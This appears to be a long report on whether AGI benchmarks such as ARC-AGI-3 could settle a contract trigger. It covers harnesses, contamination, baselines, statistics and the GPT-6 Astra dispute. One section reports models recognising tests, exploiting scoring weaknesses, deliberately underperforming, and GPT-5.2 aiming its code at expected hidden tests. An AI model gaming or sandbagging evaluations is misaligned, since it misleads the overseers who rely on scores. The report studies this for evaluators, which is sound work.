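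Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which could reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. An average task takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The best entry in that year's ARC Prize contest scored 24%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%.

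Some of this progress may have come from the kind of preparation Chollet wanted to exclude. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's exact matching of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The record strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, which is easy to find online, but it is much weaker evidence that Google trained the model on millions of imitations.

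### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting, then apply lessons from the early levels to the later ones. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

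ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "humans score 100%", which is true of people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A clause that required "human-level" performance on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify which figure applies.

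The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level, evaluators divide the human baseline by the AI's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. The baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

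At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four leading models that the foundation listed, at 0.5%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

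| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was being compared with the more successful testers. The result contradicted the foundation's forecast that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

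People were much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra would therefore not have met a definition of AGI that required it to be both better and cheaper than people at these games.

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from Astra's earlier turns. Astra works out each move in hidden reasoning and then gives a visible reply. The standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra puts in that reply and discards the rest of the reasoning behind earlier moves. Astra partly compensated by inventing a compact notation for objects, controls and plans. The adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when a game runs long.

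OpenAI had objected to the standard arrangement in July. In OpenAI's own experiment, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet agreed that general settings available to every customer are fair, though he saw "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different ones.

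ARC Prize had been more worried about harnesses written for the games themselves. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter's features, by contrast, help with any long task. The adapter also gives a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not fully solve them that way.

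A contract that named only "a score on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore have been ambiguous between two scores, even if it had specified the official leaderboard. In April the foundation wrote that official scores would not use a harness, which it defined as anything beyond a basic shared prompt. Since Astra's release it has published both kinds of score. One party to a contract signed in April could insist on the original rule, while the other could rely on the current leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, the adapter score, without naming the harness. Even a contract that specified the standard harness would need to fix the reasoning effort, since Astra's scores with that harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

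The choice of harness also affects claims about progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

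By late November, ARC Prize listed several newer models at or near the top of the scale, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to get its perfect score.

Teams using smaller, open models are not far behind if they build a system specially for the games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for a system that ran for nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, which gave them another kind of memory. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices. By Chollet's argument, the people who made those choices deserve part of the credit for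 such a score, so it is weaker evidence about the underlying model.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated the warning after Astra's result, because the games have predictable rules and definite endings, unlike many real problems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but disputed Greg Brockman's claim that Astra was AGI, and expected it to struggle with open-ended work. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, which gives the warning some support.

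A developer could fairly ask what result would ever be enough. AI took about five years to pass 85% on the first version of ARC-AGI, at most 15 months on the second and less than six months on the third. ARC Prize describes the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target" and is already considering what should come next.

Chollet answered an older version of this complaint in 2019. When a program beats people at chess, critics often decide that chess never required intelligence, which looks like changing the rules. Chollet replied that the critics were interested in how people learn chess. The program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, so its skill was never good evidence that the program itself was intelligent.

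ARC Prize can also point out that it has changed only its tests since 2019, not its definition of intelligence. Each new test contained tasks that untrained people could do and the best AI could not. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the third version exposed a real weakness. The model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3's public games it was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, even with OpenAI's preferred settings. If ARC Prize ever failed to find tasks that untrained people could do and the best AI could not, its own reasoning would not justify another version.

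This is a good defence of a research programme, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gap is, because designers who look for tasks that AI fails will find some even if such tasks are rare. It also doesn't help the parties to a contract. If they named whichever version of the benchmark was newest, ARC Prize would control the trigger, and if they named one version, they would still be bound by it after researchers had switched to a later one.

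ARC Prize is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. Such a test might be valuable, but most people have never made a scientific discovery or designed an AI system, so ARC Prize could no longer defend it as a measure of what ordinary people can do on their first attempt.

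## Why a test score may not settle whether a threshold has been crossed

If Microsoft and OpenAI had written a benchmark and a pass mark into their contract, they could have avoided arguing about what AGI is, but they might still have disagreed about what a passing score proved. A score depends on the system's ability, but also on its training data, the choice of tasks and the evaluators' effort.

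### Whether the tasks measure the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A written driving test, for instance, measures knowledge of road signs well but parking ability poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

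Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and over a quarter took at least some tasks from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity. The review covered academic tests that predate the current models. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations more systematically, using data on pay.

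Many newer tests favour work that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in programming and mathematics because software can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore over-represents the work on which AI has improved fastest. Agents' Last Exam leaves out open-ended design because a program can't easily check it, so a high score would be weak evidence that an AI can do a designer's most creative work.

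The choice of tasks matters even within software. METR estimates that its choice of tasks often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, partly because one type of task can happen to be common at a particular length. If a model's measured horizon is 20 hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from 10 to 40 hours.

The best remedy is to define the range of work and then draw tasks from it at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks did this. The parties to a contract could agree on the range when they sign and draw the tasks only when a test is due, so that neither side could pick tasks that suit it. A random draw would not settle a disagreement over whether physical work belongs in the range.

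### The people behind the human baseline

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. The same model can then score above "human level" on one test and below it on another because different people took the tests.

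The human baseline also depends on how researchers combine people's results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI chooses and interprets research experiments, used 24 experts with experience directly related to their tasks, each paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. On average, the better of two randomly chosen experts outperforms two-thirds of all experts, so this baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance. Beating it is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability, but it would be the wrong baseline for a contract that referred to the median professional. A baseline that rests on two or three people per task will also be noisy.

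METR's baseline probably errs in the other direction. METR thinks its human times likely overestimate how long an expert would need, because they are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

Romero and colleagues propose a common scale based on the whole world's population. A task's level is −log₁₀(p), where p is the share of people who could do it, so a task that one person in 100 could do is at level 2 and one that one in 1,000 could do is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so they use a language model to estimate p from the results of people who did take a test. They checked this method by predicting a full group's results from those of its subgroups, which is easier than predicting the results of billions of people who have never taken such tests. Most people would also fail at skilled work, so the world's population is a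 low standard for it.

A contract about paid work would do better to follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard requires evaluators to state the experts' fields and their education or experience, and recommends calculating in advance how many people the comparison needs.

### Test material in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model trains on the questions or answers of a test it will later take. The best documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem's text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only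 its ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

Faulty problems also distorted the scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%, so further gains could have come largely from memory or lucky guesses.

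OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests miss parts of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Nobody can correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount without knowing how many tasks are too easy and how many are impossible. A contract that had adopted SWE-Bench Pro on OpenAI's advice would now depend on a test that OpenAI no longer recommends.

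Private tasks, checked by people independent of the developer, are the best protection. They may stay private only until the first test, because evaluators usually have to send them to the developer's servers. A contract should therefore provide for new tasks each time the developer asks for a finding.

### How hard the evaluators try

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance from a system. It includes the choice of harness, which raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Whether the model passed a plausible threshold of 50% would therefore depend on which harness was used.

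In a controlled comparison, Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) found that changing only the harness could move one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from a structured harness, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The problem may therefore persist as models improve.

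A test score also depends on the computing budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit stops the model on the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a tight limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave models budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size and found substantial gains in several fields, and newer models usually reached higher scores.

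McFadyen and several of the co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies the same idea to time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. A contract with an eight-hour threshold would therefore have to specify a token budget as well as a harness.

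AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one, provided the conditions are realistic. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, the model learned whether each answer was right and could keep trying, up to 999 times, which is help that few employees get. A contract could set the budget at what a professional would charge for the same task, which would also prevent a developer from passing by spending more than any customer would pay.

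### Best performance and reliable performance

A system that can do a task may not do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure this inconsistency with 544 questions that they consider easy for people. In one, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models.

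The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass the strict version, a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly in each of four runs, for 16 correct answers in all. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed in every run, and the rest came from questions on which its answers varied.

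Small differences on a single try can become large ones under the strict rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the strict rule. Some of that gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to about 67.4%.

Vision was the main weakness, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning did little to correct it. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-based questions but only 3 points on visual ones.

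These results are good evidence that the models are unreliable on some simple tasks, but weaker evidence that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, below the top models' scores on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had removed any question that fewer than three of four people solved, which raised the human score. They tested people once, on one question from each family. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of a family's four questions, they would get all four right about 68% of the time. Nobody has measured people under the strict rule, so we can't say that a model's 86% is below human level.

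The questions are not typical of everyday use either, because Kelly and colleagues chose ones that at least one model had failed. But 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the failures were not limited to the models used to choose the questions.

Showing that a system is highly reliable takes many tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a perfect record would be convincing evidence of a lower failure rate. But if 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and METR's method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

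For work where mistakes are expensive, a contract should require repeated success on each task and a human baseline measured the same way. An average score is enough if someone will check the work anyway.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR has struggled to add hard tasks as fast as models learn to do them. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But by its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks.

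METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left little evidence of the limits of its ability. David Rein of METR warned that the result was very imprecise.

According to METR's March note, reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so finding that a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold would have required extrapolation. METR's November test contains much longer tasks, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' report on it still warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

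A saturated test can still show that a threshold has been crossed. If the threshold is 50% and every new model scores 99% on a sound test, the models have clearly passed, even though the test can no longer rank them. Saturation is a problem when the threshold lies beyond the test's hardest tasks. The remedy is to build tasks well above the threshold before any system gets near it. This is expensive because each human attempt at a month-long task means paying someone for a month.

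### How precise one score is

Suppose a contract sets a pass mark of 50%, and a system completes 104 of 200 tasks, or 52%. Another random sample of tasks from the same range of work would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which measures the typical size of this sampling variation:

√(s(1 − s) / n)

If a system completes a share s of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s) / n). For 52% of 200 tasks, this is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 45% to 59%, so the test does not clearly show that the system can do half of the work. A system that could do exactly half would score 52% or more about 30% of the time.

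The parties could instead require a score high enough that a system with a true success rate of 50% would reach it at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% significance test).

| Number of tasks | Standard error near 50% | Score needed to show more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | about 56% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | about 54% |
| 1,700 | 1.2 points | about 52% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | about 51% |

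For a score of 52% to show with 95% confidence that a system's true success rate is above 50%, the test would need about 1,700 tasks ((1.645 × 0.5 / 0.02)²). Even then, a system with a true success rate of 52% would pass only about half the time, because its score would fall below 52% as often as above it. Giving that system an 80% chance of passing would take about 3,900 tasks. If each task took an expert seven hours, as in GDPval, completing all 1,700 tasks once would take nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

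These figures are valid only if the tasks are unrelated. If five tasks use the same spreadsheet and a system can't read it, the system fails all five, and together they provide little more information than one. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises to 6.1 points, the interval widens to between 40% and 64%, and a score of 52% would be enough only if the test had about 5,100 tasks.

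Miller found an effect of this size in DROP, a real benchmark that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

A system's results also vary from one run to the next. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, when the same 15 tasks were run again with the same model and settings. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but can't correct for unrepresentative tasks.

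If an AI model grades the test, the choice of model adds more uncertainty to the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored factors such as the grading model and the wording of its instructions.

The parties could avoid most of these calculations by making the score itself the trigger, so that 100 correct tasks out of 200 would always be enough. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it means accepting more mistakes. A system that could do only 48% of the work would pass about 30% of the time. If its developer could try four times, each with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one pass would be about 75%.

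### When money depends on the score

A developer that gains from a high score has a reason to train its model for the test. Krakauer notes that AI laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, which makes the results harder to interpret than those of ordinary psychological tests. Teaching a model bookkeeping so that it passes a bookkeeping test may make it good at bookkeeping. But if the developer teaches only the test's formats and recurring questions, the score rises more than the ability, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

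Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Messing's analysis of the leaderboard's data suggests that a better-designed grading process could reduce the possible range of gaming by about 43%, but would not eliminate it.

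A developer could benefit from a low score if reaching AGI triggered new safety duties or required it to make a payment. Under the 2019 clause, by contrast, OpenAI would have wanted evaluators to draw out its system's best performance, while Microsoft would have preferred a cautious test. A developer that wanted a low score could miss a pass mark by choosing an unfavourable setting, without damaging the model. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4% at very high reasoning effort and 74.3% at low effort.

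A model's own behaviour can also affect its score. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that some exploit weaknesses in the scoring or deliberately underperform in certain conditions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a mild example, in which GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning about a programming problem that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" and used its knowledge of a later version of the software to satisfy those tests. This shows that a model can work towards what it expects the grader to check, not only towards what the instructions request. It is weak evidence of an intention to deceive, since programmers also write code with tests in mind.

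A system's score can overstate its ability if it exploits the scoring, or understate it if it deliberately underperforms, and evaluators can't correct for either unless they know which is happening. They can reduce the risk by using new private tasks, limiting the number of attempts and choosing the settings themselves. They should also inspect records of how the system reached its answers, which may require more access than a developer volunteers. Finally, they could compare the system's test results with its performance on similar work for customers. If it does much better on the test, it may have learned the test. If it does much worse, the developer or the model may have deliberately lowered the score.

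## The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 6, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that it had arrived. Other people who had seen the same test results disagreed. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft no longer depended on the answer, so nobody had to settle the dispute. An expert panel asked to decide would have faced much the same argument.

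### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman was most direct with reporters at the launch, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He also said, more cautiously, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Siegler, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

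Before the launch, Brockman was less sure which model would count as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold". He called the definition "blurry" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

Brockman's remarks contain two partial definitions of AGI. He told Stratechery that the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, however it stores its memories. Fortune (2026) reports that he also linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, meaning a model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would. Evaluators would test these abilities in different ways, and he did not say how well Astra had to do at either.

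Sam Altman told CNBC in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025), and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he has since called it an irrelevant marketing term. Yet Siegler writes that Altman, like Brockman, was already presenting Astra's launch as a moment people might look back on as the arrival of AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that three OpenAI executives gave different answers about progress towards AGI: one said it would come by the end of the year, another said it was 80% of the way there, and the third called it a spiritual concept.

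On September 6, Huang posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI models, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The claim could still be true, but nobody can check it without a definition.

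Brockman could speak freely partly because the clause was gone. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft might have argued that OpenAI's president had declared AGI and so lifted the limits on Microsoft's computing power. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI made no official declaration and treats "the AGI era" as a historical claim, which is harder to disprove than a claim that Astra passed a test.

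### How Astra compares with older tests

On September 10 the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and no direct evaluation of Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The table gives examples from its comparison.

| Test | What a system must do | Evidence about Astra |
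|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
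| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Needs a robot; OpenAI's launch results cover software |

Results from earlier GPT models are reasonable evidence of Astra's conversational ability, since Astra is unlikely to be worse at conversation. These results are weaker evidence of its originality, because the Lovelace Test depends on what the designers of a particular system can explain.

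It is hard to say that Astra failed any of the scored tests. A result of 57.9% is a failure only if the pass mark is higher, and the AGI Society lists no pass marks for these benchmarks.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

One test in the comparison has a pass mark. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They regarded success on eight tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

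Seven of the tasks are within reach of a capable person or professional:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

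The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy discovery, all with little or no human help. The pass mark is eight, so a system that did all of the first seven would still have to do at least one of these three, and hardly any human can do any of them.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is fair criticism of the pass mark if AGI means ordinary human ability. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by turning to the ten tasks after helping to develop *A Definition of AGI*. The dates don't support this, because Marcus and Brundage made their bet on the tasks about ten months before that paper came out, and long before Astra.

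On launch day, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, reproduces the remark. Marcus wrote it before anyone had properly tried Astra on the tasks, so it isn't evidence that Astra failed them.

Astra's published results are most relevant to two of the tasks. It finished almost all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning, but these games are small grid puzzles, far simpler than most commercial video games. According to OpenAI, it also converted at least one important proof into a form a computer can check, but the task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs.

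### A result from a stronger model

That proof is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, and on September 10 the AGI Society described it as still subject to independent scrutiny. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a late-October interview with Altman, describes OpenAI's internal experiments as proving Navier-Stokes, but it does not independently verify the proof.

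According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Of this work, only the formalising and verifying count as evidence that Astra is AGI. Huang did not name a system when he said "AGI has arrived", so he could cite the internal model as well.

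The wording of a contract would decide whether OpenAI could combine the internal model's mathematics with Astra's skill at using computers. The 2019 agreement referred to a single "system", which would have ruled this out, but the Charter refers to "systems", which arguably allows it.

Outsiders also know much less about an unreleased model. Anyone with access to Astra can look for its mistakes, but OpenAI chooses which of the internal model's results to publish. If the proof is correct, it is excellent evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow a film or keep a company's accounts.

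### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposed a way to compare definitions of AGI in June 2026, three months before Astra's release. The framework, called DAF-AGI, grades the definitions themselves on whether independent people could use them to settle a claim. It has five criteria:

1. **Testability:** competent people would agree on the result of the test.
2. **Breadth:** the system must succeed across different fields that nobody can change after seeing its results, or on kinds of task it was not prepared for.
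3. **Autonomy:** the definition states whether the system must set its own goals.
4. **Comparison:** the definition specifies the standard or the group of people to compare the system with.
5. **Stability:** the rule gives comparable results over time.

Aguilera Briones chose one example of each main type of definition and graded it low, partial or high on every criterion.

| Definition based on | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
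|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental tests (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

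The framework gives no total, because a single number would hide the differences. It adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. For the Charter, the audit records that OpenAI wrote the definition and has not disclosed who inside the company may revise the wording. ARC-AGI gets much better grades, but the people who wrote it still largely control its tasks. Aguilera Briones does not treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong.

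Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim is persuasive partly because *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its standard. But that paper requires a system to match the adult across the whole range of mental abilities, while the claim is based only on the tasks where AI does better.

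Aguilera Briones assigned all the grades alone, concedes that nobody else has tested whether they would assign the same grades, and calls the result a plausibility argument. Some of the grades are open to challenge. For example, *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for testability, although two people applying it could choose different questions and reach different scores.

### The same definitions applied to Astra

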